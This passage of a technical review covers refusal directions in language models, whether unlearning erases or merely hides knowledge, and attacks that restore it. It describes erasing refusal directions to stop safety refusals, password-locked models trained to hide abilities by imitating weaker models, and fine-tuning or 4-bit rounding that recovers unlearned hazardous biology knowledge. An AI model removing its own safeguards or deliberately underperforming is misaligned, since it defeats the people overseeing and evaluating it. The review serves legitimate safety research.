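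The evidence on freezing is mixed. Li and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Shen Li and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, in which freezing did preserve refusal. Those studies froze whole layers or whole rows and columns of matrices, so they don't directly contradict the result for individual weights. Li and colleagues tried to reproduce the layer method but couldn't identify a unique set of safety layers.

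### How many directions does refusal have?

Wollschläger and colleagues dispute the idea of a single refusal direction. They searched for sets of perpendicular directions $b_1,\dots,b_N$ such that every mixture with non-negative weights also controls refusal:

$$\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i:\ \lambda_i\ge 0,\ \text{not all zero}\Big\}.$$

Such a set is called a cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the directions inside the cone worked poorly, though this happened more slowly in larger Qwen models.

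Two perpendicular directions may still belong to one mechanism. Erasing one in early layers can weaken the other in later layers, because the layers in between mix directions. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter test called representational independence. Two directions pass if erasing either one doesn't change how strongly the other is present in the activations at any layer. They trained several directions to meet this condition as closely as possible. Each was less effective than the original direction, but in Gemma-2-2B, erasing four or more together stopped more refusals than erasing the original.

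The researchers conclude that several independent mechanisms produce refusal. However, the directions had similar training targets because the researchers generated the target answers by erasing the original refusal direction. They acknowledge that this may have limited how distinct the directions could become.

The direction also varies with the reason for refusing. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, professional advice and questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

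Yet adding any of them had much the same effect. In 31 of 33 combinations of model and direction, the model refused at least 88% of the requests it should refuse and at least 85% of the harmless ones. The refusals differed in style. The direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, for instance, and others produced disclaimers about professional advice. The similar refusal rates are weaker evidence than they appear, because at these strengths the models were refusing almost everything.

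Erasing the directions gave less uniform results. The table shows the share of previously refused requests, across all categories, that the models stopped refusing.

| Direction erased | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category, lowest to highest | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0.0–14.1% |
| Mixture of all categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

A direction calculated from one category of requests usually worked badly on the whole set, while one calculated from a mixture removed most refusals. Some of the low figures are puzzling. Joad and colleagues write that erasing their general safety direction suppressed safety refusals, but in this table it stopped only 1.8% of refusals in Gemma.

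Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals to answer questions about things that don't exist. They matched the two kinds of request in topic and wording, which may be why they found more similar directions, with cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where the directions were closest. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals was 80–86% accurate on the other kind, but one trained on the other kind was only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals, not far above guessing.

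Models also refuse some harmless requests by mistake. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that the activations for these refusals spread over more dimensions than those for justified refusals, so erasing a few directions may not correct the mistakes.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, instead asked how many directions are needed to control a behaviour. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the number of directions beyond which adding more no longer helps to induce or suppress it. For safety refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, that number was one, and several different directions worked about equally well.

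They got a very different result for what they call general refusal, which includes cases where an instruction tells the model to decline everything, even a question about nuclear fusion. Erasing five directions had little effect on it in Llama and made Qwen incoherent. Erasing the safety directions barely affected it either. A model following an instruction to refuse uses its general ability to follow instructions, and it would be surprising if erasing a few directions could remove that ability without other damage.

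The two results aren't strictly comparable, though. Wang and colleagues derived the safety directions from requests and the general ones from completed responses, so the general directions may capture the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. Their five-dimensional subspaces failed, but a different set of five directions might work.

### Many directions, one decision

A cone of five dimensions and control through one direction sound incompatible, but they answer different questions. Suppose a later layer calculates a single score $s=w^\top x$ and the model refuses whenever the score passes a threshold. Erasing a direction $\hat r$ lowers the score by

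$$(w^\top\hat r)(\hat r^\top x).$$

Any direction that overlaps enough with both $w$ and $x$ can push the score below the threshold. With thousands of dimensions, many directions meet this condition, and some of them are perpendicular to each other.

A small example also explains the pattern Joad and colleagues found. Suppose an activation has three numbers. The first is a general signal to refuse, the second marks requests for medical advice, and the third marks requests for private data. A harmless request produces $(0,0,0)$, a medical one produces $(1,1,0)$, and one for private data produces $(1,0,1)$. The model refuses if the first number is above 0.4.

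The medical and privacy directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding either one to the harmless request raises the first number to 1, so the model refuses. But erasing the medical direction from the privacy request leaves $(0.5,-0.5,1)$, and the model still refuses. The average of the two directions is proportional to $(2,1,1)$. Erasing this average turns the privacy request into $(0,-0.5,0.5)$ and the medical one into $(0,0.5,-0.5)$. The requests still differ in the other two numbers, but the model refuses neither because refusal depends only on the first number.

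Real networks are not this simple, but some measurements suggest something similar. Joad and colleagues broke activations down into features and found a small core active across all kinds of refusal, plus many features specific to one subject or style. Reblitz-Richardson found that just before the model starts its response, activations vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in all four models tested. A decision carried by so few dimensions is probably easier to control with one direction.

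### What the small footprint means

An unedited chat model can already write both a refusal and an answer, so an edit that stops it refusing only has to change which one it writes. The edit by Arditi and colleagues uses no examples of harmful answers, and a single direction could not store them. The content of the edited model's answers must therefore come from the original weights.

Models seem to learn the choice to refuse late in training. Reblitz-Richardson compared OLMo-3 before and after post-training and found that the two directions separating harmful from harmless requests had a cosine similarity of only 0.155. The model's representation of moral content had formed during pre-training, and post-training rotated it without rebuilding it. But refusal may not be entirely new in post-training. In 2024, Kissane and colleagues reported that models without chat training also refuse some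 requests, and that refusal directions from chat models work in them too.

The fact that few parameters need to change to remove refusal therefore doesn't show how much dangerous information a model can give. A model may have none to give once it stops refusing. When Arditi and colleagues asked an edited Gemma 7B how to make a bomb, it didn't refuse, but its recipe was for a harmless mixture based on baking soda and citric acid.

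## Are the parameters that remove a capability the ones that store it?

The parameters that remove a capability are not necessarily the ones that store it. Deleting a weight can break a capability because the weight stores information the capability needs, or because the rest of the model needs that weight to use the information. Training can also suppress an answer by changing weights that had no part in storing it. Some experiments suggest that information is harder to restore when unlearning changes the weights that store it, but none of them fully isolates the effect of which weights are changed.

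### Breaking, restoring and storing

Consider a tiny network that knows one thing, Ana's phone extension, which is 7. Its input $x$ is 1 when the question is about Ana, and its output is

$$y=g\,a\,x+b\,x,\qquad a=7,\quad g=1,\quad b=0.$$

The weight $a$ stores the number, and $g$ works as a switch. Suppose someone removes the answer by setting $g$ to zero.

| Weight | Does zeroing it in the original network break the answer? | Can changing it alone restore the answer once $g=0$? | Does it store the number? |
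|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | Yes | No | Yes |
| $g$ | Yes | Yes | No |
| $b$ | No | Yes | No |

Setting $g$ back to 1 and setting $b$ to 7 both restore the answer, but setting $b$ requires someone to supply the 7. To show that an answer was still stored, retraining must therefore restore it using data that doesn't contain it.

If the network had a backup copy of the number, $a$ would still store it without being necessary.

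### Tracing a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit with ROME partly by causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's name and then restores activations. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked fact by fact whether tracing predicts where an edit will work. For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they measured how much of the answer's probability returned when they restored the MLP activations in five neighbouring layers. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers.

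If edits worked best where the model stores the fact, edit success should correlate positively with the tracing results. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. Layer choice explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. More convincing evidence comes from other editing methods and goals, including lowering the probability of the true answer without inserting a new one. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success on average, and adding tracing results never raised that by more than 3.2 percentage points.

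Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute to the residual stream. That would explain why ROME can edit facts that tracing locates far from the edited layer. But a successful edit is limited evidence about where a fact is stored, because it may override the old answer without removing it from the weights. Tracing doesn't resolve this, since it identifies the activations that carry a fact rather than the weights that store it.

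### Does unlearning need the right weights?

Tracing may be bad at finding where a model stores things. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They worked with the columns of each MLP's second matrix, which the layer adds to its output in varying amounts. They trained a model on questions about fictional authors, then on a second set of authors while letting only a random 10% of these columns change. They then tried to make the model unlearn the second set by changing either the same columns or a different random 10%.

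The right columns gave no clear advantage. Lee and colleagues scored each run by the area under a curve of forgetting against retention, where higher is better. With one common unlearning method in Llama-3.1-8B, the right columns scored 0.619 and the wrong ones 0.625. Across four methods and two models, the average gap between paired runs never exceeded 0.018, and no difference was statistically significant. With five runs per condition, a small benefit is still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

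In the same study, three published methods for choosing which columns to unlearn also did no better than random selection.

In the tiny network, for example, setting $b$ to −7 cancels the answer without changing $a$, so the number would count as forgotten in an output test. Lee and colleagues used scores that depend on how much of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest, and they didn't try to restore the forgotten answers.

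Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) tested whether small image classifiers retain information about a class after unlearning it (*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*). They unlearned one of ten classes by training either the half of the weights with the largest gradients for that class, a random half, or all of them. Accuracy on the class fell to zero each time. They then tried to identify other images of the forgotten class by comparing their activations with those of five example images. This identified 93.2% of the images after training the largest-gradient half, 93.9% after training the random half and 93.6% after training all the weights, compared with 41.5% in a model retrained without the class.

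However, the gradient method found hardly any weights specific to a class. The weights it picked for one class overlapped about as much with those it picked for another class as with those it picked using the data to be kept. So the experiment shows that this way of choosing weights doesn't help, but a better one might. Torkzadehmahani et al. (2025), in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, report that choosing weights by their role in memorization gives better trade-offs than earlier selection methods.

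### Changing the layers that look facts up

Editing the right location might matter more for whether a removal lasts. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) tested this by comparing two ways of locating facts about which sport an athlete plays. Output tracing, which includes causal tracing, ranks parts of a model by their effect on the final answer. The other method finds where the model retrieves the fact. Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the sport from the activations after each layer, then selected the MLPs in the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose quickly. Later parts of the model mostly turn the retrieved sport into an answer.

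They then fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing only the selected parts. The output-tracing, fact-lookup and random selections all covered the same number of parameters. Edits to the fact-lookup layers carried over best to multiple-choice questions, which the fine-tuning hadn't used. Models edited there chose the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere.

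Guo and colleagues tested whether the edited models still stored the old facts by retraining them on the true sports of half the athletes and asking about the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the forgotten answers after edits guided by output tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. The dataset has three sports, so guessing would get about a third right. If the percentages are plain accuracies, 20% is no better than guessing, and this test gives no evidence that the old answers remained after the lookup edits.

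This is good evidence that the choice of layers matters, but it comes from one task. When the edit covered every athlete in a sport, retraining on half of them taught the model the answer for the rest. On the CounterFact statements, retraining recovered almost nothing, regardless of which layers were edited. Classifiers were also less able to identify the original sport from the activations after lookup edits, but this is weaker evidence because the layers were chosen partly with similar classifiers.

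Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, reached a similar conclusion by looking for vectors in the weights that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use. Ablating the vectors directly removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

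### Planting data in known weights

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) stored data in known weights and tried to restore it after removal. They continued pre-training OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on a mix of ordinary text and text about 1,200 invented people, including their email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. They split the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights, excluding the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two transformer layers.

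In simplified form, a text about someone in group $g$ changes each weight by

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i-\eta\,m_i^{(g)}\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\theta_i},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the mask $m_i^{(g)}$ is 1 for the group's own weights and 0 for all others. Ordinary text updates every weight. Whatever the model learns about a person from these texts can therefore enter only through that group's 5%. With 1% or 2% per group, neither model memorised the data well enough to use. Three groups became the forget set, which occupies 15% of the eligible weights, and the other three became the retain set.

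To measure precision, Boglioni and colleagues scored each weight by how much unlearning had changed it. Precision is the probability that a random weight from the forget set's 15% scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere. Suppose unlearning moved two weights inside that 15% by 3 and 1, and two outside it by 2 and 0. The inside weight moved more in three of the four inside-outside pairs, so precision is 0.75. Perfect targeting gives 1 and indiscriminate changes give 0.5. They also tried other scores, such as how far unlearning reversed the original change, and reported the best result for each method.

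They tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit edits a few MLP matrices, MemFlex uses gradients to select which parts of the model to train, and SimNPO trains the model to make the forgotten answers less likely. They compared these with an oracle that is given the true location and may change only the weights there. Its simple objective raises the error on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. The table gives results for email addresses.

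| Method | Precision, 1B | Precision, 7B | Forgotten tokens still predicted, 1B | Forgotten tokens still predicted, 7B | Change in MMLU score, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 63.2% | 37.1% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 0.500 | 36.8% | 1.6% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 0.512 | 17.7% | 9.8% | −28.8 |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 0.911 | 1.6% | 1.6% | −1.5 |

No existing method was much better than chance at picking out the weights that store the data, and the precision scores were nearly the same for the other kinds of data. The oracle's high precision follows from its design, and it is probably below 1 because some of the weights the oracle was free to change stayed the same. A method with a precision near 0.5 may still have changed the right weights. SimNPO, for example, can change weights throughout the model, so it may have changed the right ones along with others.

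The researchers then tried to recover the data by fine-tuning each unlearned model on questions about other invented people, whose details it had memorised and not unlearned. They counted how many of the 100 forgotten people had details that leaked at least once in 200 attempts. The models treated with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many people's email addresses, SimNPO's leaked fewer, and the oracle's leaked the fewest.

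Boglioni and colleagues take this as a sign that precise unlearning erases data while imprecise unlearning only hides it, but their other results complicate that reading. For phone and licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle, despite its low precision. These numbers are harder to guess than email addresses, so they should give a cleaner test of what remains in the weights. The oracle had a clearer advantage in side effects. In the 7B model, SimNPO lowered the MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the data, while the oracle lowered it by at most 1.5. SimNPO's damage to the model may partly explain why it leaked so little.

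The study also lacks a matched control that applies the oracle's objective to a different random 15% of the weights, so the oracle's success could come partly from its objective or from changing few weights. Earlier experiments had such controls but had other limitations.

| Experiment | Known storage location | Same method tried on other weights | Attempt to recover the information |
|---|---|---|---|
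| Lee and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Habbati and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, from activations |
| Guo and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Boglioni and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |

The missing experiment is to run the oracle on both the right weights and the wrong ones, then attack both models. It would also help if the data to forget and the data to keep were of the same kind. In LACUNA, a model that has to forget some people's email addresses has to keep a different kind of detail about others, so a method could suppress everyone's email address and still pass.

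### From planted data to natural capabilities

In ordinary training, every text can change every weight, so nothing confines one person's details to a random 5% of them. The models in LACUNA memorised less than models trained on the same data without masks, which suggests that the masks made them store the data in an unnatural way. Boglioni and colleagues themselves doubt that memories are always localised in models of this type. They suggest confining sensitive data to chosen parameters during training, as other researchers have done with whole capabilities.

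The random placement also puts some methods at a disadvantage. AlphaEdit and MemFlex select whole matrices or modules, but the planted weights are spread evenly across all the eligible ones, so there is no right module to select. If natural storage is more clustered, these methods could be more precise on real memories than in this test. Boglioni and colleagues found that models could also memorise data planted in whole attention heads and MLP neurons, so it should be possible to test this directly.

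Capabilities differ even more from the planted data, because a skill such as coding is connected to other skills, while nothing else in the model depends on an arbitrary string like a licence number. Kum and colleagues found more than one region whose deletion stops a model from coding, so there may be no set of weights that corresponds to the planted 5%.

### Backups and self-repair

In natural models, deleting a component may also mislead us about what it does. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that knocking out one attention layer during factual recall increased another layer's effect, which made up for some of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this self-repair in several models but described it as imperfect and noisy.

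Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads help to write that name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three lowers the model's preference for the right name, initially 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

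Gong and colleagues also prove that no score computed for single components in the intact model can reliably find such backups. A dormant backup and a useless component can have identical activations, gradients and deletion effects until the main component is removed. Scores for choosing which weights to delete have the same problem, since researchers usually compute them in the intact model too. Gong and colleagues instead measure how much each head's importance grows after they remove the main heads. By this measure, a true backup ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model.

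Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that deletion switches anything on. They studied how four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the strength $\lambda$ of that signal, from 1 in the intact model to 0 with the signal removed and −1 with it reversed. The contribution of a later component $r$ roughly followed a straight line:

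$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda.$$

Suppose $\text{own}_r=1$ and $\gamma_r=-2$. The component contributes −1 in the intact model, working against the verdict, and +1 once the signal is gone. Its response to the signal never changed, although it looks like a backup that has just started up. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components, of which 68 clearly responded to the signal in this way, and 52 of those had a negative slope. They had selected components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth, so the proportions may not hold for models in general. In the GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test also behaved like this.

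The disagreement matters for storage. If a backup restores the score after a deletion, the model may hold a second copy of the information. If the score recovers because a component stops opposing the signal, there may be no second copy.

### Entangled knowledge

Even if researchers find the weights that store a capability, other abilities may depend on them too. Removing the capability would then damage those abilities wherever the information is stored, and keeping the damage within a given limit could require changing more parameters. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* by varying how much a model's knowledge of biology overlaps with the rest of its knowledge.

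Researchers trained six models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. The models differed in the share of training steps, from none to all, in which biology articles could update only a small reserved part of each layer. As that share increased, the model's final activations for biology and other subjects grew further apart. The researchers then applied three standard unlearning methods to each model, without using any information about which weights were reserved.

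With two of the three unlearning methods, the damage to other knowledge was about four times lower in the most separated models than in the ordinary one at the same level of forgetting. With the third, it was about 1.3 times lower, and the error ranges overlapped. Subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, showed the same pattern with two of the methods but no clear pattern with the other.

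Wybitul and colleagues kept the data and the unlearning methods the same, so neither can explain the difference. But their training procedure also concentrates biology knowledge in a few weights, so the benefit could come partly from where that knowledge is stored and not only from how much it overlaps with other subjects. They stopped unlearning once the models predicted biology text slightly worse than a model trained without it, and they didn't test whether the knowledge could be restored.

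## How can one tell whether a removed capability is gone?

A model may fail a test after unlearning because the information is gone from its weights, or because the model no longer uses information that is still there. The score is the same either way, so researchers train the model a little more and measure how much of the old performance returns. In most such experiments on language models, a small amount of training brings back most of what unlearning had removed, sometimes even when the training data contains none of the answers. Even if performance doesn't return, the information may still be in the weights.

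### Measuring recovery against a control

This procedure is a relearning test, and the unlearning literature usually calls it a relearning attack. The rise in score can mislead, because a capable model can also learn the material afresh from the retraining data. A fair test needs a control, which is a model that never had the knowledge and gets the same retraining. Let $s_\text{orig}$, $s_\text{unl}$ and $s_\text{ctrl}$ be the scores of the original model, the unlearned model and the control, all after that retraining. The recovered fraction is

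$$R=\frac{s_\text{unl}-s_\text{ctrl}}{s_\text{orig}-s_\text{ctrl}}.$$

It is 0 if the unlearned model does no better than the control and 1 if it does as well as the original.

Suppose unlearning lowers a model's score from 80% to 25%, and retraining raises it to 70%. A control model that never had the knowledge gets the same retraining, and $R$ is the retrained model's lead over the control divided by the original model's lead over the control. If the control reaches 30%, $R=40/50$, or 80%, and most of the knowledge was still in the weights. If the control reaches 65%, $R=5/15$, or 33%, and most of the apparent recovery was ordinary learning.

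For a large language model, the ideal control would be a second model pre-trained without the material, but training one is usually far too expensive. Researchers can instead choose retraining data that can't teach the answers on the test.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on the rest. They chose facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of different events. Each dataset had five groups of 157 questions. They retrained Llama-3-8B on four groups (628 questions) for up to six passes and tested it on the fifth. If unlearning had only given the model a general tendency to answer badly, retraining should remove that tendency and also bring back its answers to the fifth group.

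Three of the datasets covered knowledge from pre-training: dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions grouped by subject, and a filtered version of WMDP (a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons). Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the model's error on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. RMU disrupts the model's activations on the forget set and preserves them elsewhere. The third method trains the model on wrong answers.

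One study divided each unlearned model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from pre-training, the ratio was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Retraining still recovered much of the forgotten material when RMU, one of the unlearning methods, was applied so heavily that accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%.

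The ratio leaves out the control, so it somewhat overstates recovery. If the original model scores 75% and the unlearned one 66%, the ratio is 88%. A control that guesses among four choices scores 25%, which makes $R$ $41/50$, or 82%. The correction is small here, but it matters when little is recovered, since a model that guesses would still get a ratio of 33%.

The fourth dataset gave such a case. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on the birth years of invented people, then applied unlearning to remove them. The ratio was high again for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. They also retrained a model that had never seen these birth years, and it scored at most 31.2% on the test group. If the original model scored close to 100%, those two methods may have removed nearly all of what it had learned about the birth years. This is some of the best evidence that unlearning can erase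 facts from a language model, but it comes from one dataset of facts the model had only just learned. Deeb and Roger warn that tests on such facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from pre-training.

### Abilities known to be present

One can check a relearning test on models known to retain their hidden abilities. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training them to perform well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then fine-tuned the locked models without the password.

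For programming and maths, training repeatedly on a single good solution often restored most of the hidden performance. Restoring MMLU performance took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution. Someone who retrained on only a handful of MMLU questions could have wrongly concluded that the ability was gone. Training on one type of problem also unlocked others, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password.

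The quality of the examples also mattered. Training on a weaker model's solutions left performance below the hidden level, however many solutions the researchers used. Even good examples didn't fully restore the model's ability to explain mistakes in code, because RL had trained it to explain them better than the examples did. A relearning test can therefore underestimate an ability that exceeds what the testers can demonstrate.

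Deeb and Roger ran a similar check. They taught a model invented birth dates by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide some dates while still giving others. The hidden dates had to remain in the first half because those weights no longer changed. Accuracy on the hidden dates fell to 35%, and the relearning test brought it back to 83%.

### Undoing unlearning in 16 steps

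Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how little retraining is enough to restore an unlearned capability in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then tried to recover it with 11 techniques that changed the prompt, activations or weights. Each fine-tuning run used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. The table shows accuracy on the biology part of WMDP for five of the unlearning methods. Its last column rates conversation quality from 0 to 1.

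| Method | After unlearning | After the most effective change to weights or activations | $R$, with a control at 25% | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 71% | | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24% | 71% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 67% | 91% | 0.13 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 66% | 89% | 0.76 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 70% | 0.68 |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 24% | 0.12 |

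For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. TAR resisted best, but the TAR model could barely hold a conversation, so its resistance is weak evidence that the capability was gone.

Che and colleagues did not retrain a model that had never learned the biology, and $R$ is calculated on the assumption that such a model would still be guessing after retraining. If it could instead reach 40% accuracy from general knowledge, $R$ for RMU would fall from 70% to 55%. But the same techniques raised the original model's accuracy by only one point, which suggests that they taught very little new biology. If so, most of the recovered answers must have come from the unlearned models' own weights.

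The study also reports that robustness "lies on a low-dimensional robustness subspace". Che and colleagues made a table with 65 models as rows, the 11 techniques as columns, and the increase in accuracy as entries. Three patterns across the columns accounted for 89% of the variation, so a model's response to a few techniques largely predicts its response to the rest. These patterns describe test results, not where knowledge sits in the weights, so they don't imply that changing three weights would restore the biology knowledge. The finding may not generalise, because all the models came from one original and most were snapshots from the same eight unlearning runs.

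For 64 of the 65 models, the best fine-tuning run recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt. Testing with prompts alone can therefore miss knowledge that a little training brings back.

### Recovery from harmless text

The retraining data need not be about the forgotten subject. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called BLUR, which uses retraining text at three levels of relevance to that subject. For a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books, the most relevant text described Harry Potter, the next was about wizards and magic, and the least relevant was Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless filler text. More relevant text appeared to restore more of the forgotten knowledge.

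In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that much of this pattern came from the amount of training. The sets of text had different sizes, so one pass through a larger set meant more training steps. When they gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the best score during training, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. On the Harry Potter test, Lorem Ipsum restored about as much as text about Harry Potter. These runs took at most 30 steps of 16 examples each. Lorem Ipsum contains no facts about the books, so any facts that came back must already have been in the weights. But the score measures how closely the wording matches the original model's answers, so some of the recovery may be in style rather than facts.

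Yoon and colleagues argue that when retraining restores unlearned answers, the sentence structure of the retraining data matters more than its topic. They made Llama-2-7B forget ten authors from TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, and then tested whether retraining restored those authors' full names. One retraining set had other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test. With one unlearning method, after 50 steps of unlearning, the first set restored no names even after long retraining, while the second restored them within a few steps.

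This is surprising because the answers in the first set could contain the names the test asked for, while none of the forgotten names appeared in the second set. A typical answer in the first set was "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait."

Yoon and colleagues' explanation is that unlearning mostly suppressed the wrong words. An answer has a template, such as "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. During unlearning, the model's error rose much more on the template than on the name. Retraining on other authors restored the template, and the name came back with it. When they instead ran unlearning on paraphrased questions with varied structures, the errors on the two parts stayed balanced, and after 50 steps of unlearning, retraining no longer restored the names.

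The comparison is weak because the questions with similar structure were about authors the model had not unlearned, while the others were about authors it had just unlearned. Training on the similar questions may have worked partly by rewarding answers from memory. Comparing two sentence structures for the same authors, none of them unlearned, would separate this effect from that of sentence structure. The BLUR data are also weak evidence for the claim, because sentence structure differs little between the three levels.

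The change to the weights can also be low-rank. Yoon and colleagues report that LoRA restored the forgotten names faster and more fully than training all the weights. This makes sense if retraining only has to restore a way of answering.

### Neurons that cancel an answer

The suppression can also happen inside the network. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, measured how much each activation contributes to a forgotten answer $y$ by multiplying its value by its gradient:

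$$A_i=h_i\,\frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial h_i}.$$

The activation $h_i$ makes the answer more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if $A_i$ is negative. If unlearning erased the fact, the positive contributions should shrink. In most of the models Yang and colleagues tested, the negative contributions grew much more than the positive ones shrank. They conclude that unlearning mainly creates "spurious unlearning neurons", which cancel the answer while the neurons that encode it stay largely intact. Further training can then bring the answer back by weakening the cancellation.

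They tested this by making two 3-billion-parameter models forget facts about celebrities and then retraining them on a tenth of the forgotten facts. In Llama-3.2, accuracy on the remaining facts rose from 0% to 68% after unlearning by gradient ascent, which raises the error on the facts to be forgotten, and to 48% after gradient difference. When they added a penalty to gradient difference to stop negative contributions from growing, accuracy rose only to 15%.

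This supports the explanation, but guessing may account for some of the apparent recovery. Yang and colleagues stopped unlearning when accuracy on the forget set reached 33%, apparently the level expected from guessing. The 0% starting score therefore probably covers only questions the models had got wrong, where any random change in the answers looks like recovery. After retraining on 1,000 ordinary instructions, none of the Llama models scored above 33%, so guessing could explain their results. One Qwen model reached 64%, which is harder to explain by guessing. Some percentages also match fractions such as 13/19 and 1/21, so some tests may have had only about 20 questions.

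### Recovery by rounding the weights

Forgotten answers can return without any training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, rounded the weights of unlearned models to 4 bits, as developers often do to save memory. With unlearning methods designed to preserve other abilities, the models showed an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before rounding and 83% after.

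They explain this by the size of the unlearning update. With $N$ bits, a simple quantizer rounds each weight to a multiple of

$$\Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

If the largest weight in a group is 0.08, the step $\Delta$ is 0.01 at 4 bits and 0.000625 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.0312 to 0.0316. At 4 bits, both values round to 0.03 and the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to 0.03125 and 0.031875, so they remain different.

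Zhang and colleagues also had the control that most studies lack, a model fine-tuned without the material to be forgotten. The table shows scores for knowledge of BBC news articles. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the answers to be forgotten less likely. The methods differ in whether they also train on retained text or keep the model's outputs on that text close to the original model's.

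| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits | $R$ at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 66.4 | 54.4 | |
| Trained without the articles | 33.1 | not reported | 36.0 | |
| Gradient ascent, with training on retained text | 28.9 | 26.9 | 50.1 | 77% |
| Gradient ascent, with similar outputs on retained text | 27.1 | 29.0 | 50.9 | 81% |
| NPO, with training on retained text | 46.1 | 44.2 | 51.4 | 84% |
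| NPO, with similar outputs on retained text | 36.6 | 37.2 | 53.7 | 96% |

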